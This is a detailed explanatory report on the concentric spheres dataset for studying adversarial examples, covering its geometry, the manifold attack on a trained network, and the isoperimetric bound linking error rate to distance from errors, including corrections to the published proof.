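# The concentric spheres dataset and adversarial examples in high dimensions

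## The two-spheres task and the geometry behind it

The concentric spheres dataset is a synthetic classification task for studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong although they lie very close to inputs it gets right. Every data point lies on one of two spheres with a common centre in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier has to tell from the point's coordinates which sphere it lies on. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google Brain introduced the task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) because they wanted a case simple enough to analyse with exact mathematics.

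Gilmer and colleagues posted their paper to the preprint server arXiv in January 2018 as *Adversarial Spheres*, and it appeared under that name as a workshop paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In the workshop abstract, they described the dataset as a first step towards testing a hypothesis about image models. A later arXiv version has the longer title, but the old name is still in use. It appears in the title of *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021), and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, includes an "adversarial sphere bound" among its theorems.

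### Explanations on offer in 2018

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter its label. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see. Much larger random changes did far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Networks with a different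 design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so the pockets were not specific to a single training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can shift every input by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the shifts push the sum the same way. The sum then moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This effect grows in proportion to n, so with enough inputs, imperceptible shifts can change the sum a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their one-step attack, with a shift of 0.25 per pixel, gave a simple linear classifier a 99.9% error rate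 on MNIST. Later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on the assumption of local linearity. They indicate that an image and its altered counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the attack direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does.

Real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, usually called the data manifold. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) reported that adversarial images lie mainly where the training distribution has low probability, whatever the attack or model. Their defence moves an altered image back towards the training distribution before it reaches the classifier. If errors lie off the manifold, a model could be perfect on real data and still have adversarial examples all around that data.

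Another proposed cause was the network's architecture. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) replaced the usual activation function, the rule that turns a hidden unit's input into its output, with steeper polynomials. They found that this helped but did not remove the problem on its own. A further proposal was that large singular values in a network's weight matrices allow small changes in the input to grow as they pass through the layers.

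Gilmer and colleagues observed that these accounts all attribute adversarial examples to a flaw in the architecture or the training procedure. Their own hypothesis requires only data with a high-dimensional geometry and a low but nonzero error rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) still saw no consensus on the mechanism.

### The dataset

Each data point x in n-dimensional space comes from one of two concentric spheres, chosen with equal probability, and is uniformly distributed on that sphere. The inner sphere has radius 1 and label y = 0, and the outer sphere has radius R > 1 and label y = 1. Gilmer and colleagues set R = 1.3 and ran their main experiments at n = 500. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* generalizes the task to any two radii and any probability q of choosing the inner sphere.

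Drawing a vector z of n independent standard normal numbers and dividing it by its length gives a point on the unit sphere. Multiplying that point by R gives a point of class 1. The points are uniformly distributed on each sphere because the density of z depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely.

The spheres task has several advantages over image datasets. Nobody can write down the probability density of photographs, so any claim that an altered photograph lies on or off the data manifold rests on an estimate. On the spheres, a point is on the manifold exactly when its length is 1 or R. The supply of data is also unlimited. MNIST has 10,000 test images, too few to reveal an error rate of one in a million, whereas new sphere points take almost no computation to generate, and training can use new points at every step. A perfect classifier exists, and Gilmer and colleagues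 could build models provably able to learn it. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by changing the dimension n.

The symmetry also rules out one possible cause of adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) surveys a 2016 account by Tanay and Griffin, in which the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one label to the other, tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. Points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, so that mechanism does not apply here.

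Gilmer and colleagues wrote that their choice of R = 1.3 "was arbitrary" and that they had not explored in detail how the gap between the spheres affects adversarial examples. They also placed all the data on two infinitely thin shells for simplicity. R does not affect distances within the inner sphere, where the paper's central theorem applies, but it determines the gap between the classes.

### Two measures of error

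The error set E is the set of all points of the data distribution that a given classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues measure it in two ways. The error rate μ(E) is the probability that a random data point falls in E. The average distance to the nearest error, d(E), is the mean straight-line (Euclidean) distance from a random data point to the closest point of E, counting points inside E as distance zero. In their theorem, E contains only errors on the inner sphere.

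Papers on defences usually report the probability that a random point has an error within some fixed distance ε, rather than d(E). Gilmer and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest error on the spheres varies little from point to point, so d(E) is roughly the largest ε at which a model can still show substantial robustness.

In these terms, the puzzle of adversarial examples is that μ(E) and d(E) are both small at once. There is no reason to expect this in low dimensions. Take a circle of radius 1 and a classifier that errs on one point in a thousand. If the errors form a single arc, a random point on the circle is on average about 1.27 from the nearest error (own calculation). For errors to lie close to every point, the arc would have to be split into many tiny pieces spread around the circle. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues shows that errors need not be scattered this way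 in high dimensions, where even a single compact region of errors lies close to most points. Their first network classified 20 million random points correctly, yet random points on the inner sphere were on average only 0.18 from an error.

### Where the points of a high-dimensional sphere lie

If x is a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average. The average of x₁², the square of the first coordinate, is therefore exactly 1/n. As n grows, the distribution of x₁ approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/n, a fact that Gilmer and colleagues use in their proof. At n = 500 the standard deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045. The component of x along any direction fixed in advance has the same distribution.

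If we call that direction north, x₁ is a point's height above the equator. At n = 500, 95% of the sphere's surface has a height between −0.088 and 0.088, which is within about five degrees of the equator. On a globe, where n = 3, a band of the same height holds only about 9% of the surface. The table shows this trend and the height at which a polar cap holding 1% of the surface begins. I calculated these figures from the exact distribution of a coordinate, whose square follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2.

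| Dimension n | 95% of the surface has a height within | A cap with 1% of the surface starts at height |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | ±0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.23 |
| 500 | ±0.088 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | ±0.020 | 0.023 |

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the last column with drawings in which a cap of fixed measure spreads from the pole towards the equator as the dimension rises.

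In 500 dimensions, a random point on the unit sphere should lie near the equator for almost every choice of north, which is impossible in three dimensions. The squares of its coordinates must sum to 1, and 500 coordinates of size about 0.045 are enough, because each square is about 0.002. If one coordinate were large, the others would have to be smaller overall, which is very rare among random points.

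Distances between random points follow from the same fact. For points x and y at radii r and s, the squared distance is r² + s² − 2x·y. The last term depends on how far y extends in the direction of x, which is nearly always close to zero. What remains is √(r² + s²):

- about 1.41 (√2) for two points on the inner sphere;
- about 1.84 (1.3 × √2) for two points on the outer sphere;
- about 1.64 (√2.69) for one point on each.

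The values for a single sphere agree with *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), which also gives r√2 as the exact median, because x·y is as often positive as negative. The value across spheres is this report's own calculation. The spread is narrow, with 95% of the distances between inner points falling between 1.35 and 1.48 at n = 500 (own calculation). Gilmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, or about 50 million pairs, and the closest pair was still 1.25 apart. The Gaussian approximation predicts a minimum of about 1.23 (own calculation).

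A sample of any practical size is therefore extremely sparse, and an error 0.18 away is far closer than any other point the sample is likely to contain. The nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, also fails at these distances. It copies the label of the closest training point, but a new point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 from training points on its own sphere and only about 1.64 from those on the inner sphere. With equal numbers of training points on each sphere, the method would assign nearly every point to the inner sphere and do no better than chance (own calculation).

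### The ideal classifier

Points in the two classes differ only in length, so the ideal classifier compares the length of x with a threshold. Any threshold between 1 and 1.3 classifies every point correctly. The best choice is the midpoint, 1.15, which puts every data point 0.15 from the decision boundary. No classifier can guarantee a larger margin, because each point x on the inner sphere has a counterpart at 1.3x on the outer sphere, only 0.3 away. The decision boundary has to cross the segment between them, so one of the two is at most 0.15 from it.

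A shift of 0.15 crosses this boundary only if it points straight outwards from the inner sphere or straight inwards from the outer one. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to x, so a random shift of 0.15 from the inner sphere raises the length only from 1 to about 1.01. A random shift would have to be about 0.57 long to raise it to 1.15 (own calculation). Moving any distance along either sphere leaves the length unchanged, so the ideal classifier makes no errors on the data manifold. Its error set E is therefore empty, and d(E) is undefined.

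The spheres dataset differs from another synthetic dataset that Gilmer and colleagues mention, on which even a perfect classifier is vulnerable to perturbations of a certain form. They wanted a problem that is not hard to solve. Any error on the spheres comes from the trained model, since the data contain no ambiguous points or wrong labels.

No linear classifier can separate the two spheres, because any hyperplane with the whole outer sphere on one side has the inner sphere on that side too. Neural networks don't have this limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cited the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer can represent any function to any desired accuracy if the layer has enough units. They added that the theorem doesn't cover whether a training algorithm will find the function.

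## Searching for errors on the sphere, and the first trained network

Gilmer and colleagues began with an ordinary training run at n = 500, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has about 1.5 million weights (own calculation). The hidden layers, but not the output layer, use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs to a standard mean and spread across the current batch of data.

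The network outputs a single number, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability p that the point lies on the outer sphere. The loss for a point is −log p if it lies on the outer sphere and −log(1 − p) if it lies on the inner one. The loss is close to zero when the network is highly confident in the right label, and it grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in the wrong one.

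Gilmer and colleagues trained the network with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They drew 50 new points at each of one million steps, so the network trained on 50 million points and had no fixed training set to memorise. Even so, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.23 away from the nearest of the roughly 25 million training points on that sphere (own calculation).

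They then drew 10 million new points from each sphere, and the network classified all 20 million correctly. If the true error rate were 1.5 per 10 million points, a sample of 20 million would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, so the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 1.5 in 10 million (own calculation). Gilmer and colleagues describe the rate as less than one in 10 million, which is likely but slightly stronger than this limit supports.

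### The manifold attack

Random sampling is a poor way to look for errors this rare. Gilmer and colleagues instead searched for them with gradients, using a method they call a manifold attack. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with the input, and adjusts the input to raise it. Starting from a correctly classified point x on a sphere of radius r, it works as follows:

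1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the n coordinates of the current point, using the true label.
2. Take a step of size 0.01 along the gradient. With only two classes, raising the loss is the same as raising the probability of the wrong class.
3. Divide the new point by its length and multiply it by r, which puts it back on the sphere where it started.
4. Check the network's label for the new point and return to step 1, for up to 1,000 steps.

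If g is the uphill direction, one round replaces x with r(x + 0.01g)/‖x + 0.01g‖, where the double bars stand for length. Step 3 undoes almost all movement straight outwards or inwards from the centre, so the search only makes progress along the surface.

Gilmer and colleagues stopped the search at the first misclassified point when they wanted a nearby error. To find a worst case, they ran it until the loss stopped rising, however far it had moved from the starting point.

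Attacks on image models usually have a different third step, which pulls the altered image back to within some small distance ε of the original, often by capping the change to each pixel. This limit is meant to preserve the label, on the assumption that a picture of a 5 is still a 5 if no pixel has changed much. The spheres need no such limit because a point's label depends only on its length, which step 3 restores every time. Every point along the way therefore has the same true label as the starting point, and the network is wrong if it gives any of them the other label.

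A similar guarantee is harder to get for images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained a separate generative model on each class of images and searched over that model's inputs, so that every image it produced would belong to the right class. Because the generative models were only approximate, some results, such as an irregular letter A, did not strictly belong to the class.

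### Why the distance is an upper estimate

Any error the attack finds is a real error, so the nearest error to the starting point can't be farther away than the one found. It could well be closer, because the search increases the loss without penalizing distance from the starting point. The search also moves in steps of 0.01, so it can go slightly past the edge of an error region before it stops.

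Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured this kind of gap on a network small enough to check exactly. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They used binary search to narrow down the distance to the nearest error, with a verification algorithm called Reluplex that either proves no error exists within a given distance of an image or returns one. In the runs that finished, the errors found by a strong gradient attack were on average within about 12% of the true minimum distance, measured by the largest change to any pixel. In many cases, though, the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found. They attributed this to gradient descent settling in a local minimum, and restarting it after a few random steps did not help much.

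The 12% figure doesn't apply to the spheres, because the attack that Carlini and colleagues tested was designed to make the distance small and the manifold attack was not. An exact check of the spheres network also wasn't feasible at the time. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Carlini and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred units, and the spheres network has 2,000.

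### Errors close to almost every point

Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors from 100 random starting points on the inner sphere, and the mean distance to the nearest error found was 0.18. The distances vary so little that 100 points are enough to estimate the mean.

A typical point is 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest pair of 10,000 random points is 1.25 apart, about seven times as far. Seen from the centre of the sphere, these distances are angles of about 10 and 77 degrees (own calculations).

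Random sampling around the starting point would not have found them either. The part of the sphere within 0.18 of a given point is about 10⁻³⁷⁴ of its surface (own calculation), so a random point will almost certainly never land there. A gradient search finds errors because it has a direction to follow at each step. Whether 0.18 is as large as geometry permits depends on the network's error rate, and the 20 million samples gave only an upper limit on that rate.

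### Three slices through the decision boundary

To see what the network had learned, Gilmer and colleagues drew three slices through the 500-dimensional space. Each slice is a plane through the spheres' common centre, spanned by two perpendicular directions, and the slices differ only in how those directions were chosen. The two spheres appear as circles of radius 1 and 1.3, and the best possible decision boundary as a circle of radius 1.15. The colour of each point shows the network's label for it.

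In the plane spanned by two random directions, the network's boundary nearly matches the ideal circle. All of its training points had length exactly 1 or 1.3, so the network placed the boundary sensibly without any data between the spheres.

For another slice, Gilmer and colleagues kept one random direction and pointed the other at a worst-case error. The boundary in this slice is badly stretched along the direction of the error. The network confidently labels some points with a length of more than 2, well beyond the outer sphere, as inner-sphere points.

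The last slice is the plane spanned by two different worst-case errors. In this plane the network misclassifies the whole outer circle, and every point on that circle is a possible data point.

A network can misclassify a whole circle and still make no mistakes on 20 million random points because a plane is a tiny part of a 500-dimensional space. On average, only 0.4% of a random point's squared length lies in any given plane, and the chance that more than a tenth of it does is about 4 × 10⁻¹² (own calculation). Even if the network misclassified every point of the outer sphere that was this closely aligned with the plane, it would make only about four errors per trillion random points on that sphere. The area of an error region in a slice is therefore a poor guide to how common the errors are. The directions in the last slice also came from a search for the worst errors available, and a random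 slice would be very unlikely to come near them.

Gilmer and colleagues saw the same contrast when they tested the network away from the data. They drew 10,000 random points at each of a range of lengths and compared the network's labels with those of the ideal boundary at 1.15. Accuracy rose quickly with distance from 1.15 in either direction, and far enough away the random points produced no errors. A gradient search still found errors at lengths as small as 0.6 and as large as 2.4.

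### What happens at other dimensions

The problem does not appear in two dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on only 100 points from two circles, then checked its labels on a dense set of points covering the plane. They found no errors on either circle.

They also repeated the search at dimensions in between. In the January 2018 version of the paper, the highest dimension at which they could train the network so that the search found no errors, near or far, was around 60. In the later version, the search found no errors below n = 100. At n = 100 it found some, and the mean distance to the nearest error levelled off at about 0.7 as training continued. At n = 500 the distance levelled off at about 0.18.

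An error at a distance of 0.7 is hardly an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it is about 41 degrees away. Among 10,000 random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, the closest pair would be about 1.0 apart (own calculations). The errors at n = 100 are somewhat closer to a typical point than that, and those at n = 500 are seven times closer. The sweep therefore indicates that errors can exist on the sphere without being near most of the data, and that they became close to typical points only at higher dimensions.

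Raising n doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the same number of training points then covers the sphere more thinly and the network has more to learn. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes the spheres in the 500-dimensional experiment as "under-sampled". On that reading, some of the apparent effect of dimension comes from having too little data.

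At low dimensions, the attack's failure to find errors does not show that there are none. The attack could have stalled in a local maximum of the loss at every starting point and missed errors elsewhere on the sphere. Research on defences has run into this problem repeatedly. For example, Carlini and colleagues recount that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018 proved vulnerable once other researchers attacked them. On the two circles, the dense check of the whole plane is much stronger evidence than a search, but nobody can repeat it at n = 60, where a grid with only ten values per coordinate would have 10⁶⁰ points.

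### Errors on the manifold and errors off it

Gilmer and colleagues designed the manifold attack to test the view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Song and colleagues reasoned that a classifier fails off the manifold because it was trained on little data from there.

That can't explain the errors at 0.18. They lie exactly on the inner sphere, where the data density is uniform, so each is as probable as the correctly classified point where the search started. A detector that looks for improbable inputs would not flag them, and PixelDefend could not move them anywhere more probable. Stutz and colleagues wrote that the finding, although it came from a "simplistic toy dataset", was among those "rendering the manifold assumption questionable".

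The experiment showed that adversarial examples *can* lie on the data manifold for a network with a very low error rate, but not that they usually do. The same network had closer errors off the sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues searched the space between the spheres for the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer one, they found it at an average distance of 0.0796 from the starting point, less than half the 0.18 average for errors on the sphere. An ideal boundary would have been 0.15 away. The points they found were on average 1.07 from the centre, so the shift was mostly outwards, at roughly 30 degrees from directly outwards (own calculation from the two averages).

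The off-manifold explanation may also apply less to the spheres than to real data. At any point on a sphere in 500 dimensions, 499 perpendicular directions run along the surface, and only the line through the centre leads off it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the important quantity is codimension, the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the manifold. Codimension is 1 for the spheres but is usually thought to be large for images, so images would have many more directions leading off the manifold into regions that training never covered.

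Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also point out that a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still not be robust. To be robust to shifts of size ε, it has to be right throughout a tube of that width around the data, and the tube has the full dimension of the space even if the manifold is a curve. In their experiments, they sampled the manifold carefully so that the classifier learned it perfectly, and adversarial examples still existed beside it. Later theoretical work by Haldar and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, which *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) surveys, also links vulnerability to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the surrounding space.

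*Distance Learner* (2022) used a version of the concentric spheres that allows for this gap. It keeps the radii of 1 and 1.3 but embeds lower-dimensional spheres in a higher-dimensional space, with several combinations of sphere and space dimensions. Standard classifiers had adversarial examples there too, even though they made no errors on ordinary test points. The spheres now have several fewer dimensions than the space around them, instead of just one fewer, so an attacker has many directions that lead off the data. Errors can exist in those directions even if there are none on the spheres.

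A single network can therefore have errors both on and off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found that image classifiers also have both, although *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) measured the on-manifold errors as several times farther away than the off-manifold ones.

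## How an error rate limits the distance to the nearest error

The manifold attack found errors about 0.18 from a typical point, even though the network's error rate was too low to measure. To find out how far away the errors of such an accurate network could be, Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper bound on d(E). The bound depends on the error rate and the dimension, not on the network's design or training.

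Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 0.5 and below 1, so that its error rate there is μ(E) = 1 − p. According to the theorem,

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of the standard normal distribution lies below 2.33. The O means the inequality holds up to a constant factor that does not depend on n or p.

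The proof finds the arrangement that puts errors as far as possible from typical points, then calculates that distance.

### The arrangement that keeps errors farthest away

Suppose a classifier has to get 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and we can choose which 1%. The errors are farthest from most points when they form a single spherical cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, which is analogous to the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area.

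Write E_t for the neighbourhood of E of width t, meaning all points of the sphere within distance t of E, including E itself. If C is a cap with the same measure as E, the inequality is

μ(E_t) ≥ μ(C_t) for every t > 0.

A cap therefore gains less measure than any other set of the same measure when both grow by the same width. The neighbourhood of a cap is a larger cap with the same pole, so its measure is easy to calculate.

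Gilmer and colleagues took the inequality from Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman (1977), *The Dimension of Almost Spherical Sections of Convex Bodies*. That paper, about nearly round slices through high-dimensional shapes, relies on a lemma by Paul Lévy that follows from the inequality. Sources disagree about who first proved the inequality. Figiel and colleagues credit Erhard Schmidt with the first general proof, as far as they knew, and give a shorter one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, credit Lévy and Pellegrino.

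The inequality compares neighbourhoods, while the theorem is about an average distance. The proof sketch by Gilmer and colleagues goes straight from one to the other, but the missing step is short. The average of any non-negative quantity is the integral, over all t, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. A random point x is farther than t from E exactly when it lies outside E_t, so

d(E) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − μ(E_t)] dt.

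Replacing E with a cap of the same measure never increases μ(E_t) for any t, so it never decreases the integral. Among error sets of measure μ(E), a cap therefore gives the largest average distance to the nearest error.

Figiel and colleagues measure distance as the angle between the lines from the centre to two points, whereas d(E) uses straight-line distance. An angle θ corresponds to a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2), which always increases with θ. Both measures therefore give the same sets as neighbourhoods, but assign them different widths, and the cap is still the best arrangement. The two measures nearly agree at the distances that matter here. For example, an angle of 0.1 radians corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.09996.

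Researchers have also used isoperimetric inequalities in other spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian version to noisy images, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) uses a version for rotations to study networks with random weights.

### From the error rate to the distance

Because the sphere looks the same from every direction, we can put the pole of the cap on the first coordinate axis. The cap is then the set of points with x₁ > h for some height h.

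The height follows from the measure. Because x₁ is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/n, x₁√n is close to a standard normal number. The probability that x₁ exceeds h is then about 1 − Φ(h√n). Setting this equal to μ(E) gives

h = α/√n, where α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)).

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that this limit is correct. For any fixed measure up to one half, the relative error in the height goes to zero as n grows.

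If a random point lies below the cap, its distance to the cap is almost exactly the difference in height, h − x₁. This is because nearly all points lie close to the equator, where the surface of the sphere runs almost parallel to the axis. Points already in the cap have distance zero. The average distance is therefore approximately the average of max(h − x₁, 0), where h = α/√n.

When errors are rare, only a few points have x₁ above α/√n, so taking the maximum hardly changes the average. The average of x₁ is zero, which leaves

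d(E) ≲ α/√n = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.

This is the cap bound. Without the last simplification, the Gaussian average is [αΦ(α) + φ(α)]/√n, where φ is the standard normal density (own calculation). For μ(E) = 1%, the simplification changes the result by less than 0.2%.

Gilmer and colleagues checked the approximation by sampling a million points on the sphere and averaging their distances to actual caps. The average closely matched α/√n.

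### Why a 1% cap reaches almost to the equator

On a globe, the area of a polar cap is proportional to its height from rim to pole. A cap whose rim is half a radius above the equatorial plane covers a quarter of the surface. A cap that covers 1% of the surface is a small disc around the pole.

In 500 dimensions, almost none of the sphere's surface is near the pole. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an upper bound of 2e^(−nh²/2) on the share of the sphere above height h, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷ for a cap that starts at height 0.5. A cap containing 1% of the sphere has to extend down to a height of about 0.104, only six degrees from the equator. About 96% of the cap's points lie between heights 0.104 and 0.15 (own calculations).

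The typical point is also near the equator, so it is only about 0.1 from the rim.

### How the ceiling changes with the error rate and the dimension

The table shows the cap bound at n = 500 for a range of error rates. The last column gives the average distance to a cap whose measure equals the error rate, calculated without the Gaussian approximation. All figures were calculated for this report.

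| Error rate μ(E) | α | Cap bound α/√500 | Average distance to the actual cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 0.191 | 0.190 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.20 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 0.414 | 0.406 |

The upper limit on the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 10⁻²⁰, a factor of 10¹⁸, raises the limit only about fourfold. Doubling the limit from its value at 1% requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, which is about 6,000 times lower.

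The probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds α falls roughly like e^(−α²/2), so α grows only like √(2 ln(1/μ)) as the error rate μ shrinks. Even an enormous cut in the error rate therefore moves the rim of the cap only a little closer to the pole.

At a fixed error rate, the upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error falls as 1/√n, where n is the dimension. On the unit sphere, the average distance to a cap covering 1% of the surface is about 1.19 at n = 3, 0.23 at n = 100, 0.10 at n = 500 and 0.023 at n = 10,000 (own calculations). The distance between two random points stays near 1.41, so errors also get closer relative to the spacing of the data. If a classifier has a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, keeping the same limit in 2,000 dimensions requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 6,000.

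The formula also applies to the outer sphere if we multiply every distance by R. For R = 1.3 and a 1% error rate on that sphere, the upper limit is about 0.135 (own calculation).

### Slips in the published proof

The proof sketch by Gilmer and colleagues gives the distance from x to the cap as √2(α/√n − x₁). The derivation above has no factor of √2, and small-angle geometry does not support one. A point on the equator is 0.1042 from a rim at height 0.104, but the sketch's formula gives 0.147 (own calculation). The factor would be right for the distance from the equator to the pole, which is √2, but caps of any relevant size have their rims far below the pole.

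The factor of √2 makes no difference to the theorem as stated, because the O notation absorbs constants. If the formula were used as a numerical upper bound, the bound would be 41% too high, and trained networks would appear to fall well short of it. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plotted against their networks omits the √2 and agrees with their sampled caps, so their comparison is sound. The sketch also gives α = Φ⁻¹(μ(E)), which is negative for error rates below one half, instead of the main text's correct Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)).

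The theorem itself also fails at accuracies near 50%. At exactly 50%, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so the stated bound would put every point at distance zero from an error. But the errors could fill one half of the sphere, leaving points in the other half some distance away. The average distance over the whole sphere would then be about 0.4/√n, or 0.018 at n = 500. Multiplying the bound by a constant does not help at 50%, where the bound is zero, and the constant needed just above 50% would be arbitrarily large. *From Approximation to Emergence* restates the theorem for accuracies strictly above 50%, which excludes the case where the bound is zero but leaves the problem just above it.

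Adding a constant to Φ⁻¹(p) solves the problem. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a more general theorem with such a term, and treats the result for spheres as a special case. His ceiling is

σ[√(2 ln(1/μ)) + √(π/2)],

where μ is the error rate on a class and σ is what he calls the natural noise level of the data in that class. (One equation in his paper omits the 2, but the proof needs it.) For the unit sphere, σ is about 1/√n. At n = 500, this gives 0.11 for a 50% error rate and 0.19 for 1%, compared with true values of 0.018 and 0.104 (own calculations). Dohmatob's ceiling is loose, but it holds at every error rate above zero and has explicit constants.

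The flaw matters in practice only for classifiers that do little better than guessing. At 90% accuracy, the cap bound is within 4% of the correct average, and at 99% the two are nearly equal.

### Where the bound stops

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the sphere, such as the ideal one, so it does not show that adversarial examples there are inevitable. Shafahi and colleagues came closer to showing inevitability by considering several classes on the same sphere, where every classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary running across the data. In the concentric spheres dataset, each sphere contains only one class, so a classifier need not have a boundary on either sphere.

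A neural network's output varies continuously with its input, so if the network confidently misclassifies one point of the sphere, it also misclassifies a small patch around it. A single error found by the manifold attack therefore shows that μ(E) is positive and that the theorem applies, even if 20 million random points contained no errors. The first network classified all 10 million random points on the inner sphere correctly, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. The theorem's upper limit on the distance to the nearest error is then at least 0.22, and the measured distance of 0.18 is consistent with it (own calculations).

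The cap bound is also only an upper limit, and errors can lie much closer than that. For example, a classifier could err whenever the first coordinate of a point falls into one of many narrow windows, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. It would misclassify about 1% of the sphere, but the average distance to an error would be only about 0.0025, roughly one-fortieth of the limit (own calculation). The theorem does not rule out such a classifier, so experiments are needed to show whether trained networks come near the limit.

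The theorem bounds the average distance to an error, but the inequality behind it also limits how many points can be far from one. The share of points farther than t from E is at most the share for a cap of the same size, which is about Φ(α − t√n). Setting t = 2α/√n shows that, at any error rate below one half, at most a fraction μ(E) of points are farther from an error than twice the ceiling on the average distance. For a 1% error rate at n = 500, at least 99% of points have an error within about 0.21 (own calculation). The distance to a 1% cap has a standard deviation of about 0.045 because it depends on a single coordinate.

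The cap bound covers only errors on the sphere. If shifts can leave the sphere, the gap between the classes limits any guaranteed margin to 0.15. At n = 500, the cap bound exceeds 0.15 for error rates below about 4 in 10,000 (own calculation), so below that rate the gap is the tighter limit on overall robustness.

### Lower error as the only defence

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that on this dataset "the only way to significantly increase adversarial robustness is to reduce test error". The theorem supports this for a classifier whose average distance to the nearest error is already near the maximum for its error rate, because rearranging its errors cannot move them much farther from typical points. In the table, raising the average distance from 0.104 to 0.138 requires cutting the error rate by a factor of ten.

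The conclusion does not follow from the theorem for a classifier well below its ceiling. Gathering the errors of the classifier with the narrow windows into one cap would increase the average distance to the nearest error 40-fold without lowering the error rate. The word "only" therefore depends on the separate observation that trained networks are close to the ceiling.

Reducing the error rate does not by itself guarantee robustness, because the remaining errors could still be spread so that many points lie close to one. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a procedure that turns an accurate classifier into one with a provable limit on its adversarial risk, the probability that a random point has an error within a given distance. The paper works through the concentric spheres as an example and compares the guarantee with the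 cap, the optimal arrangement of errors. The guaranteed distance falls short of the optimum by a factor that grows as the original classifier's error rate drops further below the target risk, so the guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the target risk is far larger than that error rate.

### Errors without a distinguishing mark

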